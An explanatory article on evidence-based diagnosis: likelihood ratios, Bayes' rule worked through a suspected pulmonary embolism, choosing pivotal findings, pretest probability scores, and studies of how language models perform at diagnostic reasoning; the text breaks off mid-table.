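# Evidence-Based Medicine and Whether Its Way of Weighing Evidence Can Be Built into Automated Diagnosis

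## What evidence-based medicine asks of a diagnostician

Evidence-based medicine (EBM) means making decisions about patients by combining the best available research with clinical expertise and the patient's values. It began as a way of teaching young doctors to use medical journals and now shapes clinical guidelines and medical training in many countries.

In diagnosis, EBM is largely about estimating probabilities. Suppose a patient arrives short of breath, and the doctor thinks a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung arteries) is possible but unlikely. A blood test then comes back positive. A doctor who practises EBM should be able to say how likely the clot is now and how good the research behind that estimate is, with reasons that a colleague could check. People who build diagnostic software need the same answers, and they must also decide how a program should reach them.

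### Where the approach came from

The methods of evidence-based medicine are older than its name. John R. Paul, a physician at Yale, coined the term "clinical epidemiology" in 1938 for the study of disease in individual patients and the people close to them. His follower Alvan Feinstein, who had studied mathematics before medicine, brought statistics and formal logic to the field. Zimerman (2013) recounts in *Evidence-Based Medicine* that Feinstein then proposed the department that continued this work at McMaster University's new medical school in Ontario. David Sackett, who directed the department, gathered its methods into a short course on the critical reading of research in 1978, and a series of journal articles followed in 1981.

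Gordon Guyatt, a younger member of the department, coined the term "evidence-based medicine" for a residency programme he organised around Sackett's methods, and put it into print in a 1991 editorial. The wider profession learned of it in November 1992, when the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group (1992) published *Evidence-Based Medicine* in JAMA, announcing a "paradigm shift".

The group illustrated the shift with a 43-year-old man who has just had his first seizure and wants to know whether he will have another. In the old way, a senior doctor tells the resident that the risk is high, the resident passes this on, and the man goes home vaguely afraid. In the new way, the resident searches the literature, finds 25 articles, reads the relevant one and checks its methods. This takes her half an hour and costs $2.68. She can then tell him that his risk of another seizure within a year is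 between 43% and 51%, and that it probably falls below 20% once he has gone 18 months without one.

The working group acknowledged that nobody had shown patients of doctors trained this way to have better health, and it thought it unlikely that anyone would ever run the long-term trial that could test this. It therefore recommended the approach only to doctors who found the reasoning compelling, and to sceptics who saw little risk of harm and thought the new style of practice "more exciting and fun".

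Many doctors took EBM for an attack on experience. In reply, Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Evidence based medicine*, defined it in words that most people still quote, as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in deciding how to care for an individual patient. They added that the doctor must integrate this evidence with clinical expertise. According to *What Is Evidence‐Based Pharmacy?*, many writers leave that part out and then accuse EBM of ignoring what clinicians know. In Sackett and colleagues' account, the clinician uses expertise to decide whether the research applies to the patient at all and, if it does, how to use it. Anyone who wants to automate EBM has to find a substitute for that judgement or leave it with a clinician.

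### Five steps

*Sicily statement on evidence-based practice* (Dawes, Summerskill and colleagues, 2005) sets out the usual five steps, which date back to 1992. In brief, they are ask, find, appraise, apply and review.

A case of suspected pulmonary embolism illustrates the five steps. The doctor puts the probability of a clot at 20% before any test (all figures for this patient are illustrative) and is thinking of ordering a D-dimer, a blood test for the fragments left when the body breaks down a clot. The doctor first asks, turning a general worry into a question that research can answer: among people with a suspected clot, how much does a D-dimer result change the probability that they have one? The doctor then finds studies that measured this, appraises whether their methods are trustworthy, and applies the results to the patient, taking the patient's wishes into account. Afterwards, the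 doctor reviews how well they carried out the other four steps.

Dawes and colleagues think the hardest part comes before all this, when students and colleagues have to admit that they are uncertain. Some teachers call this "step 0". Lack of time is the other obstacle. Sackett and colleagues estimated that a general physician would need to read 19 articles every day to keep up, while British consultants reported reading for well under an hour a week. Organisations such as the Cochrane Collaboration therefore find and appraise studies in advance and publish reviews of them, though in 2005 such resources covered only a small proportion of clinical questions. The shortage of time and the gaps in these resources make software appealing.

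### From a test result to a probability

Researchers measure a test's accuracy by giving it to people who might have the disease and comparing the results with a reference standard, the method they treat as correct. Suppose the D-dimer has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40%, and 200 of 1,000 people like the illustrative patient have a clot. The results fill a two-by-two table.

| | Clot | No clot | Total |
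|---|---|---|---|
| Positive D-dimer | 190 | 480 | 670 |
| Negative D-dimer | 10 | 320 | 330 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 190 of 200. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 320 of 800. Both are calculated down the columns, from people whose disease status the researchers already know. A doctor knows the test result and needs to work out the disease status. Among the 670 people with a positive result, only 190, or 28%, have a clot, so a doctor who reads "95% sensitive" as "95% likely to have a clot" overestimates the probability more than threefold. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) makes the general point that sensitivity and specificity describe how disease predicts a test result, when clinical practice needs the reverse.

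The 28% belongs to this particular mix of patients, though. With more clots among the 1,000 it would be higher. A doctor therefore needs some measure of what the result contributes on its own, which she can combine with any starting probability. The likelihood ratio (LR) does this. It is how many times more often a finding occurs in people with the disease than in people without it, and a test with two possible results has two of them:

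LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.58

LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125

A positive D-dimer is 1.58 times as common in people with a clot as in people without one, and a negative D-dimer is an eighth as common.

To use these numbers the doctor has to work in odds. The odds of a disease are its probability divided by the probability of its absence, so 20% becomes 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or one to four. The rule is then a single multiplication:

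post-test odds = pretest odds × LR

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, written in odds. The table shows why it holds. Among people who test positive, the odds of a clot are 190 to 480. Since 190 is 200 × 0.95 and 480 is 800 × 0.60, these odds equal (200 / 800) × (0.95 / 0.60), which is the pretest odds times the likelihood ratio.

After a positive result, the patient's odds are 0.25 × 1.58 = 0.396. Probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the patient's probability is 0.396 / 1.396 = 28%. After a negative result, the odds are 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.031, and the probability is 3%.

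*Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* (Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, 1994) gives a rough scale for likelihood ratios. Ratios above 10 or below 0.1 are often conclusive, while those between 1 and 2 rarely make an important difference. A positive D-dimer has a ratio between 1 and 2, and a negative one has a ratio of 0.125, close to the 0.1 threshold. The test is therefore quite good at making a clot unlikely but poor at making one likely, which can't be seen from its sensitivity alone.

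The probability of disease before a test matters as much as the test itself. Jaeschke and colleagues describe a 78-year-old woman who becomes breathless ten days after abdominal surgery, and they think most clinicians would put her probability of a clot at about 70%. A negative result on the same illustrative D-dimer would lower her probability to 23%, compared with 3% for the first patient. Few doctors would send her home with a 23% chance of a clot.

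Likelihood ratios also avoid forcing every result into "positive" or "negative". Jaeschke and colleagues worked through an older lung scan for pulmonary embolism that radiologists reported in four grades. The likelihood ratios were 18.3 for "high probability", 1.2 for "intermediate", 0.36 for "low" and 0.1 for normal or nearly normal. For a patient with a 20% probability of embolism before the scan, these results change the probability to 82%, 23%, 8% and 2%. If every scan except a normal or nearly normal one is counted as positive, the three upper grades share a likelihood ratio of 1.23, and a "low probability" scan slightly raises the doctor's suspicion when it should lower it.

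### How far to trust the number

This arithmetic assumes that the sensitivity and specificity are correct, but they come from studies, which can mislead. EBM therefore involves two kinds of weighing. Clinicians weigh how far a finding shifts the probability that the patient has the disease, which the likelihood ratio measures. They also weigh how far they can trust the body of studies that supplied the numbers, by appraising the research and using formal rankings of study designs.

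Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett devoted a companion article to the validity of diagnostic studies, and told readers to judge validity before looking at the results. Their example is carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a substance in the blood that early researchers hoped would reveal bowel cancer. In the first study, 35 of 36 patients had raised levels, and healthy people had much lower ones. But all 36 patients had advanced cancer that their doctors already knew about. When later researchers tested people with earlier cancers and people with other gut diseases, the test was far less accurate, and doctors abandoned it for diagnosis and screening. Putting the first study's figures into Bayes' rule would have given a badly wrong answer even if the arithmetic was correct.

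If a dozen large, careful studies all found that the D-dimer had an LR+ of 1.58, the certainty of that research would be about as high as it gets, but a positive result would still raise a patient's probability of disease only from 20% to 28%. In everyday speech, "strong evidence" can mean either that the research is certain or that a result greatly changes the probability of disease, so a doctor who hears that there is strong evidence on the D-dimer can come to think a positive result is alarming.

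Many later errors in diagnosis come from confusing how much weight a finding carries with how certain the research behind it is. People treat an extreme likelihood ratio from a poor study as settled, or they discard an informative symptom because nobody has studied it well. The working group warned in 1992 against automatically rejecting untested signs. Some ask for randomised trials, which suit questions about treatment, when they want to know how accurate a test is. Sackett and colleagues wrote that answering this question requires cross-sectional studies of patients suspected of having the disease.

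Weak studies leave a wider range of likelihood ratios plausible, and the sensible response is to try both ends of that range rather than shrink the ratio by some factor. If research could only place the D-dimer's LR− between 0.05 and 0.3, the patient's probability of disease after a negative result would lie between 1% and 7%. If the doctor would do the same thing at either probability, the uncertainty is harmless. Jaeschke and colleagues recommend this exercise for doubtful pretest probabilities, and it works equally well for doubtful likelihood ratios.

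### What it could mean to encode this

In 1992 the working group already expected computers to help, and suggested that laboratories might one day report test results with their likelihood ratios. That would still leave the reasoning to the doctor. Encoding the reasoning itself could mean writing fixed rules, building an explicit probability model, or instructing or training a language model to reason in this way.

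A fixed rule might tell a program to stop looking for a clot if the pretest probability is low and the D-dimer is negative. An expert weighs the evidence in advance, and the program only matches the patient to the rule. Anyone can inspect such a rule, but it is useless for patients its author did not foresee.

With an explicit probability model, the program stores the 20% as a number, looks up the likelihood ratio and does the multiplication. An explicit Bayesian module does this outside any language model. Its arithmetic will always be right, but the answer can still be wrong if the likelihood ratio is misleading, as the first one for CEA was. Neither rules nor probabilistic models are new. Howell, Corrado and DeSalvo (2024), of Google, place both in the first of three epochs of artificial intelligence.

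A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it need not contain a table of diseases and their probabilities. The probabilities it computes are for words. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* states in its subtitle that next-word probability is not pretest probability.

Developers can instruct such a model to weigh evidence properly, but the results so far are not encouraging. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence*, gave a range of models the records of intensive-care patients as the patients' condition changed. When the models' estimates moved, showing them an earlier judgement increased the error more often than it reduced it. The models also reacted more strongly to worsening breathing than to a matching improvement. Prompting did not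 fix this.

Training may go further, depending on what the developers train on. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) compared a model trained on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian reasoner with one trained on the correct answers alone. Only the first came close to following Bayes' rule, though the task was recommending flights, so the lesson for medicine is indirect. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), rewarding a small model during training raised the accuracy of its final diagnoses to 38.2%, from 30.1% with training on examples. Results like this call for care, because a model can name the right disease more often even if the probabilities it assigns along the way are poor.

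Sound updating does not have to involve numbers either. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) describes it with criteria that a clinician can score from 1 to 5. The model should revise its diagnoses in the right direction and by a suitable amount, allow for how common each disease is, and avoid counting related findings twice. A model that called a clot "very likely" after the illustrative patient's positive D-dimer would probably earn a 2, the score for a substantial overreaction.

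These examples all concern the weight of findings. On the certainty of research, *Fast information and slow evidence in the large language models era* argues that clinicians cannot yet leave the appraisal to language models, which are most reliable at retrieving and organising information.

An evidence-based diagnosis involves several steps, not just a single multiplication, and each step can go wrong separately. The steps are listed below in order, and the last two apply only to people who want software to make the diagnosis.

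1. Choose the pivotal finding, one with few possible causes, and list the diseases that could explain it.
2. Estimate the probability of disease before testing.
3. Obtain a likelihood ratio that deserves trust.
4. Combine several findings without counting the same evidence twice.
5. Decide whether to test, treat or stop.
6. Grade the body of research behind the decision, without applying the rankings mechanically.
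7. Build these steps into software.
8. Test whether the resulting system weighs evidence properly.

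## Choosing the pivotal finding and listing the possible diagnoses

A doctor has to think of pulmonary embolism before she can estimate its probability. *A novel model of clinical reasoning* (Yazdani and Hoseini Abardeh, 2020) reports that it takes about 5,000 to 7,000 distinct findings (symptoms, signs and test results) to describe all known diseases. The differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could explain a patient's findings. The doctor builds it largely from memory, and every later calculation applies only to the diseases on it.

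### Six steps from findings to a diagnosis

In 1982 Eddy and Clanton studied how expert physicians diagnose difficult cases, using 50 published clinicopathological conferences, in which a doctor reasons through a case before a pathologist reveals the answer. Hardly anyone can apply Bayes' rule in their head to every disease a patient might have, and Eddy and Clanton concluded that physicians instead turn the problem into one of comparing patterns, which people do well. They divided the process into six steps, which *When Not to Operate on Acute Cases* (Alius, Serban and colleagues, 2023) still uses as the starting point for diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

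This section uses the illustrative patient with the 20% probability of a clot and adds some details. Yesterday the patient became breathless within an hour and developed a sharp pain on the right side when breathing in. The patient also has a slight fever, a cough, a few crackling sounds over the right lung, and an arthritic knee.

1. Group the findings. The breathlessness and the sharp pain probably have the same origin, in the lung or its lining. The fever, cough and crackles form a looser group. The knee matters to the patient but has nothing to do with the present illness, so the doctor sets it aside.
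2. Choose a pivot. The doctor takes the sudden breathlessness together with the sharp pain, because few diseases cause both. Fever and cough have far too many causes.
3. List the causes of the pivot. These include pneumonia, viral pleurisy (inflammation of the lung's lining), a pulmonary embolism, a collapsed lung, inflammation around the heart, and a broken rib.
4. Prune the list by comparing each disease with the other findings. The patient has had no injury, air enters both lungs equally, and leaning forward does not ease the pain. The last three diseases become unlikely, which leaves pneumonia, pleurisy and the clot.
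5. Select a diagnosis. Three diseases still fit, so the doctor has to look for further findings that separate them.
6. Check the chosen diagnosis against every finding, including those outside the pivot. If the doctor settles on pneumonia, she should ask whether it usually comes on within an hour.

The details of a pivotal finding matter because they can greatly shorten the list of possible diagnoses. Sudden breathlessness with pain on breathing in has far fewer causes than breathlessness alone. The University of Maryland School of Nursing teaches its students to look for contrasts that narrow the list, which it calls "pivotal points", such as whether a headache is new or old and whether one leg is swollen or both.

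Conferences are an unusual setting because the expert has a complete written record and plenty of time. Eddy and Clanton acknowledged this. They believed that everyday practice works in much the same way, but a study of conferences could not establish that.

### What makes a finding pivotal

A pivotal finding has few possible causes, and a pathognomonic sign has only one. *Clinical Methods* (Walker, Hall and Hurst, 1990), a textbook on examining patients, places nausea at the nonspecific end of the scale and heavy loss of protein in the urine nearer the specific end, with pathognomonic signs beyond that. Signs that point to only one disease are rarer than textbooks suggest, and some signs described that way are better called pivotal. *Clinical Methods* includes Cheyne–Stokes respiration, a waxing and waning pattern of breathing, among its examples of pathognomonic signs, but it occurs both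 in heart failure and after strokes. Yazdani and Hoseini Abardeh give neck stiffness as specific to meningitis, but bleeding around the brain also causes it.

A red flag is a finding that calls for urgent action because its cause may be dangerous. It may have dozens of possible causes, most of them harmless. *Clinical Methods* explains, under the heading of urgency, that a clinician may rank a disease that could kill quickly above more common ones. Red flags therefore affect the order in which a doctor investigates the possible diagnoses, and they can add a disease that the pivotal finding alone would not suggest.

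A high likelihood ratio also doesn't make a finding a good pivot. Suppose a finding occurs in 60% of people with some disease and in 5% of everyone else, which gives a likelihood ratio of 12. If 1% of patients have the disease, the finding raises its probability to 11%. Nearly nine in ten patients with the finding have something else, and we can't tell from the ratio whether that could be any of two other diseases or any of fifty. Conversely, a good pivot may not help distinguish the diseases it suggests. For example, the illustrative patient's pain and breathlessness fit pneumonia, pleurisy and a clot about equally well.

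A finding's reputation is a poor guide to either property. Rebound tenderness, pain when the doctor suddenly releases pressure on the abdomen, has a positive likelihood ratio of only 1.9 for appendicitis, according to Moosapour, Raza and colleagues (2011) in *Conceptualization of category-oriented likelihood ratio*. Finding it would raise a 20% probability of appendicitis to 32%, though many physicians regard it as the hallmark of the disease.

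### When the right diagnosis never reaches the list

Suppose the doctor had chosen the fever and cough as the pivot and listed only chest infections, leaving out the clot. Under the odds rule, an unlisted disease has odds of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. No later finding can raise the clot's odds unless someone adds it to the list. Leeds, Atwa and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching heuristics and mnemonics to improve generation of differential diagnoses*, make the same point about students, who cannot weigh or dismiss a possibility that has never occurred to them.

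Eddy and Clanton's last step often can't catch such mistakes, although it should. Pneumonia would pass a check against every finding because it accounts for the patient's fever, cough, crackles, breathlessness and pain, but the clot could account for them too. Although the check can expose a diagnosis that leaves a finding unexplained, it can't distinguish between diagnoses that explain the same findings. Alius and colleagues warn that clinicians who recognise a typical pattern may skip pruning, selection and validation. Their example is a pivot of abdominal pain, signs of inflammation and loss of appetite, which looks like appendicitis. Crohn's disease, some bowel infections and swollen lymph nodes in the abdomen can look the same, but few of the mimics need an urgent operation, and surgery makes some of them worse.

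One remedy is to use more than one pivot. Leeds and colleagues taught 114 medical students four techniques for lengthening their lists of possible diagnoses. In one, the student makes a separate list for each of several small clusters of findings and then merges the lists. Over a 90-minute workshop, the students' lists grew by about a third. Only a different technique, the "mental CT scan," had a clear effect of its own. In it, the student imagines the body layer by layer from front to back and asks what could go wrong in each layer. All the students had the training, so practice may explain part of the growth. The researchers counted plausible diagnoses but did not check whether the correct one was among them.

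Doctors often begin with a hunch, and Shimizu and colleagues proposed the pivot-and-cluster strategy to work with that habit. Here the "pivot" is the diagnosis that first comes to mind, rather than a finding. The doctor then immediately recalls a prepared cluster of diseases that resemble it. A doctor who first thinks of pneumonia would automatically recall pulmonary embolism as well, whichever finding prompted the thought. Yokokawa, Noda and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the representation of distance between infarct diseases using word embedding*, ask where the prepared clusters should come from. If each doctor assembles them from personal experience, they may carry the biases that the strategy is meant to remove.

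Yokokawa and colleagues tried to compute the clusters instead. They trained a program on 15,513 Japanese abstracts about infarction (tissue death from a lost blood supply) and treated two diseases as close if their names appeared in similar contexts. The nearest neighbours of "myocardial infarction" were two kinds of myocardial infarction, angina, and ischaemic heart disease. This list is little help to a doctor who suspects a heart attack and needs to be reminded of alternatives such as a torn aorta. The clusters' agreement with the World Health Organization's classification of diseases reached at most 0.36 on an index where 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match. Similarity in text therefore seems a weak guide to which diseases a doctor should consider together.

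Sometimes no finding is specific enough to serve as a pivot. Moosapour and colleagues describe a 38-year-old woman with three months of general abdominal pain, which has so many causes that a list of individual diseases would be useless. Experienced doctors first ask which category of disease is likely. The category-oriented likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding supports a category. It is how many times more often the finding occurs in people with any disease in the category than in people whose disease lies outside it.

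In primary care, about 14% of patients with long-lasting abdominal pain have an organic disease (one with an identifiable physical cause). The category-oriented ratio is 0.78 for female sex, 0.89 for no blood in the stool, and 0.77 for pain that does not disturb sleep. Multiplying these and three similar ratios brings the woman's probability of organic disease down to about 5%, and three normal blood results bring it to just under 4%. Moosapour and colleagues give 4% and 3%, which are slightly too low. The multiplication assumes that the findings are independent, which is doubtful.

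The method also makes it easy to draw conclusions that the data don't support. Moosapour and colleagues apply the same ratios to tumours alone and reduce their probability from 4% to 0.8%. But those ratios are for all organic diseases together, and the finding could be much more or less common in people with tumours.

### Expected information gain

Once a short list exists, the doctor has to decide what to look for next. There is a formal measure of how useful a finding is likely to be. It starts from entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

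H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the diseases on the list, and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one disease is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The expected information gain of a finding is the entropy now, minus the average entropy after the doctor has looked for the finding. The average covers both outcomes, weighted by how likely each is:

gain = H(now) − [P(present) × H(if present) + P(absent) × H(if absent)]

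Suppose the illustrative patient must have exactly one of the three remaining diseases, with pneumonia at 50%, pleurisy at 30% and a clot at 20%. The entropy is 1.485 bits. If rapid breathing occurs in 80% of people with each disease, the probabilities stay the same whether or not it is found, so the information gain is zero. A good pivot is often this kind of finding. It has already excluded the diseases that are not on the list, and it doesn't help distinguish among those that remain.

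Suppose that a shadow on the chest X-ray occurs in 90% of people with pneumonia and in 10% of people with either of the other two diseases. The probability of seeing a shadow is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each disease in a patient who has a shadow.

| | Pneumonia | Pleurisy | Clot | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the X-ray | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.485 |
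| Shadow | 90% | 6% | 4% | 0.566 |
| No shadow | 10% | 54% | 36% | 1.343 |

The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average entropy afterwards is 0.954 bits and the expected gain is 0.53 bits.

A finding can have a low expected gain even if it reveals a lot when present. For example, a pathognomonic sign that occurs in 5% of people with a clot and in nobody else would confirm the diagnosis, but the doctor would see it in only one patient in a hundred, so its expected gain is about 0.02 bits.

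The measure also ignores how much harm each disease does. If a test for clots were as accurate as the X-ray is for pneumonia (positive in 90% of patients with a clot and 10% of patients with either of the other diseases), it would gain only 0.36 bits, because a clot is less probable than pneumonia. Always maximising information would therefore mean doing the X-ray first. But a missed clot can kill, while viral pleurisy usually gets better by itself, so a sensible doctor may well want the clot test first. Some diagnostic software chooses its questions by information gain, and it needs to correct for the harm each disease can do.

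The calculation is also difficult in practice because it needs the frequency of the finding in every disease on the list, and published accuracy studies usually compare one disease with everything else. Since the sum covers only the listed diseases, a finding can have a high gain even when the patient's disease is missing from the list.

### How language models do at this step

Language models are much better at naming the disease at the end of a case than at listing candidates near the start. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They revealed each case in stages and asked in turn for the differential diagnosis, the tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Medical students scored the answers against the manual's key. Many models gave fully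 correct answers to fewer than 20% of the questions on differential diagnosis. But every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the information, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study.

The 80% figure exaggerates the weakness, because an answer counted as fully correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all eight right only 27% of the time. A final diagnosis usually has a single answer, so it isn't penalized in this way. Average accuracy scores are far higher and evidently include partial credit. By that measure, the gap between the two kinds of question was about 21 percentage points, which is still large, and it persisted from older models to newer ones.

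Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on one answer too early. Their scores show that the models' lists of possible diagnoses were wrong, which fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. They also left optional reasoning settings off and tested no doctors for comparison, and the newest models they tested date from late 2025.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a more favourable result from primary care in Africa, where 83% of a model's outputs showed strong, well-reasoned consideration of alternative diagnoses. The model was commenting on a clinician's notes, however, and could earn the top rating by correctly endorsing the clinician's own list, which is easier than drawing one up from scratch.

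In practice, doctors also have to gather the findings. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) studied this with 181 cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from the complete record, so missing medical knowledge could not explain a failure. In the foresight condition, the model saw only the opening description and asked for one piece of information at a time. In the hindsight condition, it read the whole case without the diagnosis and ranked the facts by usefulness. A fresh run of the model then made a diagnosis from the opening description and the top-ranked facts.

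After three requests, the model reached the correct diagnosis in 33.1% of cases with foresight, against 73.5% with the three best facts chosen in hindsight. After twelve requests, the figures were 52.5% and 77.3%. Part of the gap came from wasted requests, since a quarter returned a fact the model already had and another 16% returned nothing. But when Ling limited the hindsight condition to as many facts as foresight had obtained, its accuracy after three requests was still 63.0%. Letting the model choose from a fixed menu of 103 targets did not help.

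The comparison is somewhat unfair to foresight, because anyone who knows that a scan came back abnormal will rank it highly, and a doctor choosing tests doesn't know this. Ling therefore treats hindsight as a reference point and does not suggest that a model could match it. Two results suggest that poor choices account for a real part of the gap. In a subset of 33 cases, Ling took wrong foresight diagnoses and gave the model one more fact from the same case. The model corrected itself 38.8 percentage points more often when this was the top-ranked missing fact than when it was another fact. On 200 separate cases, a more structured method of questioning, with no access to results in advance, raised accuracy by 14.5 points over free questioning. It is unclear which model Ling used, since the main text names GPT-5.5 and the appendix names DeepSeek V3.2, but Ling found a gap in the same direction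 with all four models in a smaller comparison of 59 cases.

Ling also measured entropy by asking the model to assign probabilities to a fixed list of diseases. Over the first three hindsight facts, the probability of the correct disease rose by 0.298 on average, compared with 0.084 over the first three foresight requests. Entropy did not reliably indicate progress, because a model can grow more certain of the wrong disease. Choosing questions by information gain is therefore only as reliable as the model's probabilities.

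Models sometimes overlook a decisive finding that is already in the case description. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested for the Einstellung effect, the habit of sticking with a familiar solution when the problem has changed, using 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a "trap" case. The trap keeps most of the control's details but replaces the findings that distinguish the original disease from a close competitor, so that the competitor becomes the correct diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid.

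GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the control cases correctly. In 51.9% of those pairs, it then wrongly gave the same diagnosis to the trap case. This trap rate was 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 diagnosed both cases correctly in only 15.8% of all pairs. Scores on the control cases were low partly because Chen and colleagues kept only patients whose two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable. Pulmonary embolism was among the diseases with the highest trap rates, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its overlap with more common conditions such as flu and anxiety. In more than a third of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning ignored the decisive finding completely.

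Chen and colleagues also built an agent around a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, that follows steps similar to Eddy and Clanton's. It drafts a list of diseases, searches the medical literature for "pivot" evidence that distinguishes them, and marks a disease down when a finding it should produce is missing. The rate of falling into the trap dropped from 43.5% to 33.8%, and the share of pairs with both cases right rose from 11.9% to 24.2%. Some of the improvement came from a store of worked examples built from training cases of the same kind as the test. With the reasoning steps alone, the agent got both cases right in 19.9% of pairs.

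## Estimating the probability before testing

Every disease on the doctor's list needs a pretest probability, and so far the illustrative patient's 20% probability of a clot has been given without a source. That figure should already include what the doctor has learned from the patient's history and the physical examination.

### How much the starting figure matters

Suppose three patients each have a negative D-dimer, with a likelihood ratio of 0.125, but their doctors start from different probabilities of a clot.

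| Probability before the test | Odds before | Odds after a negative result | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.031 | 3% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.188 | 16% |

Of 1,000 people with a negative result, about 7 would have a clot if they came from the 5% group, 30 if from the 20% group, and 158 if from the 60% group.

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the test's likelihood ratio, so if a doctor's starting odds are six times too high, the final odds will be too, however good the test is. A test far more accurate than the D-dimer would make the mistake less important. With a likelihood ratio of 0.001, even the patient who started at 60% would end up at 0.15%, and the doctor could safely ignore the difference between the three.

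### Where the figure can come from

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises doctors to start with how common a disease is in the population the patient comes from, then adjust that figure for the patient's history and examination. These rates are often hard to find. Local COVID-19 rates were easy to look up, but few other diseases have similar data.

A population figure includes people who feel well, so it misleads a doctor who forgets to adjust it for the patient's symptoms. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, imagine a 45-year-old woman with persistent fatigue who gives her age, weight and smoking status and asks for her baseline probability of diabetes. A national survey could give that probability for all women like her, tired or not, so her fatigue needs its own likelihood ratio. For heart attacks caused by a blocked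 artery, *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* likewise starts from the patient's age and sex, then applies likelihood ratios for the bedside findings.

Studies of patients with the same complaint give a closer match. Researchers follow everyone who comes in with a complaint such as long-lasting abdominal pain and count the final diagnoses. The 14% rate of organic disease that Moosapour and colleagues started from is a figure of this kind. It already accounts for the pain, so the doctor should not count the pain again.

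Such a figure can still mislead if it comes from a different setting. Suppose family doctors refer 90% of their patients with organic disease and 30% of the others to a hospital clinic. The clinic would then find organic disease in 33% of its patients, compared with 14% of all the family doctors' patients. A doctor who used the clinic's figure in a village practice would order too many tests.

### The revised Geneva and Wells scores

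For some diseases, researchers have combined the most useful findings into a validated score. The revised Geneva score for pulmonary embolism, for example, uses eight findings. *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* (Heston and Hwang, 2026) lists them with their points.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age over 65 | 1 |
| Previous clot in a deep vein or the lungs | 3 |
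| Surgery or a leg fracture within the past month | 2 |
| Active cancer | 2 |
| Pain in one leg | 3 |
| Coughing up blood | 2 |
| Heart rate of 75 to 94 | 3 |
| Heart rate of 95 or more | 5 |
| Pain on pressing the deep leg veins, with swelling of one leg | 4 |

A total of 0 to 3 points means a low probability, 4 to 10 intermediate, and 11 or more high. When the score's developers checked it on new patients, about 8% of the low group, 28% of the intermediate group and 74% of the high group had a clot.

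If the illustrative patient is 50 years old and has a heart rate of 90, the total is 3 points, which is low. But if the patient's arthritic knee hurts, a literal reading of "pain in one leg" adds 3 points and moves the patient into the intermediate group, even though the doctor had sensibly disregarded the knee. A heart rate of 95 would by itself also move the patient into that group.

The patient's sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain add no points because the score is meant for people whose doctor already suspects a clot. It is misleading for anyone else. A healthy 70-year-old with a heart rate of 80 and a sore knee scores 7 points, so software that ran the score on everyone in a waiting room would put this person's probability of a clot at about 28%.

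The widely used Wells rule includes the doctor's own opinion. It gives 3 points if no other diagnosis is more likely than a clot, which is enough on its own to move a patient out of the low-probability group. This item lets a doctor account for things a checklist leaves out, but two doctors may answer it differently, and a program would need some way to answer it. Heston and Hwang cite studies in which the two scores were about equally accurate.

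### Local records and judgement

A hospital can also count the diagnoses in its own records. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* used the records of 660 patients at a large American medical centre, of whom 43% had sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), 16% had an abnormal heart rhythm, and 11% had heart failure. These percentages would be good starting estimates for the next patient on the same wards but far too high for a patient at a walk-in clinic.

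Records also include only the diseases that somebody found. Heston and Hwang cite an estimate of 370,000 deaths related to clots in the veins or lungs in six European countries in one year. Doctors had diagnosed only 7% of these cases before death. If a hospital misses clots, its records will make them look rare, and its doctors may then look for them less often.

In practice, most doctors rely on judgement, which is fast and can take account of details that no score includes. But AHRQ reports that clinicians generally overestimate the probability of the disease they are considering, both before and after testing. It suspects that medical teaching contributes, since teachers reward students for suggesting extremely unlikely diseases.

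### Clinicians and GPT-4 on the same five cases

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, compared a language model's probability estimates with clinicians'. They used a survey from 2018 and 2019 in which 553 American clinicians had estimated probabilities for five short cases with scientific reference answers. They gave each case 100 times to GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's leading model. Four of the cases asked for a pretest probability.

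| Case | Reference | Clinicians' median | GPT-4's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 72% |
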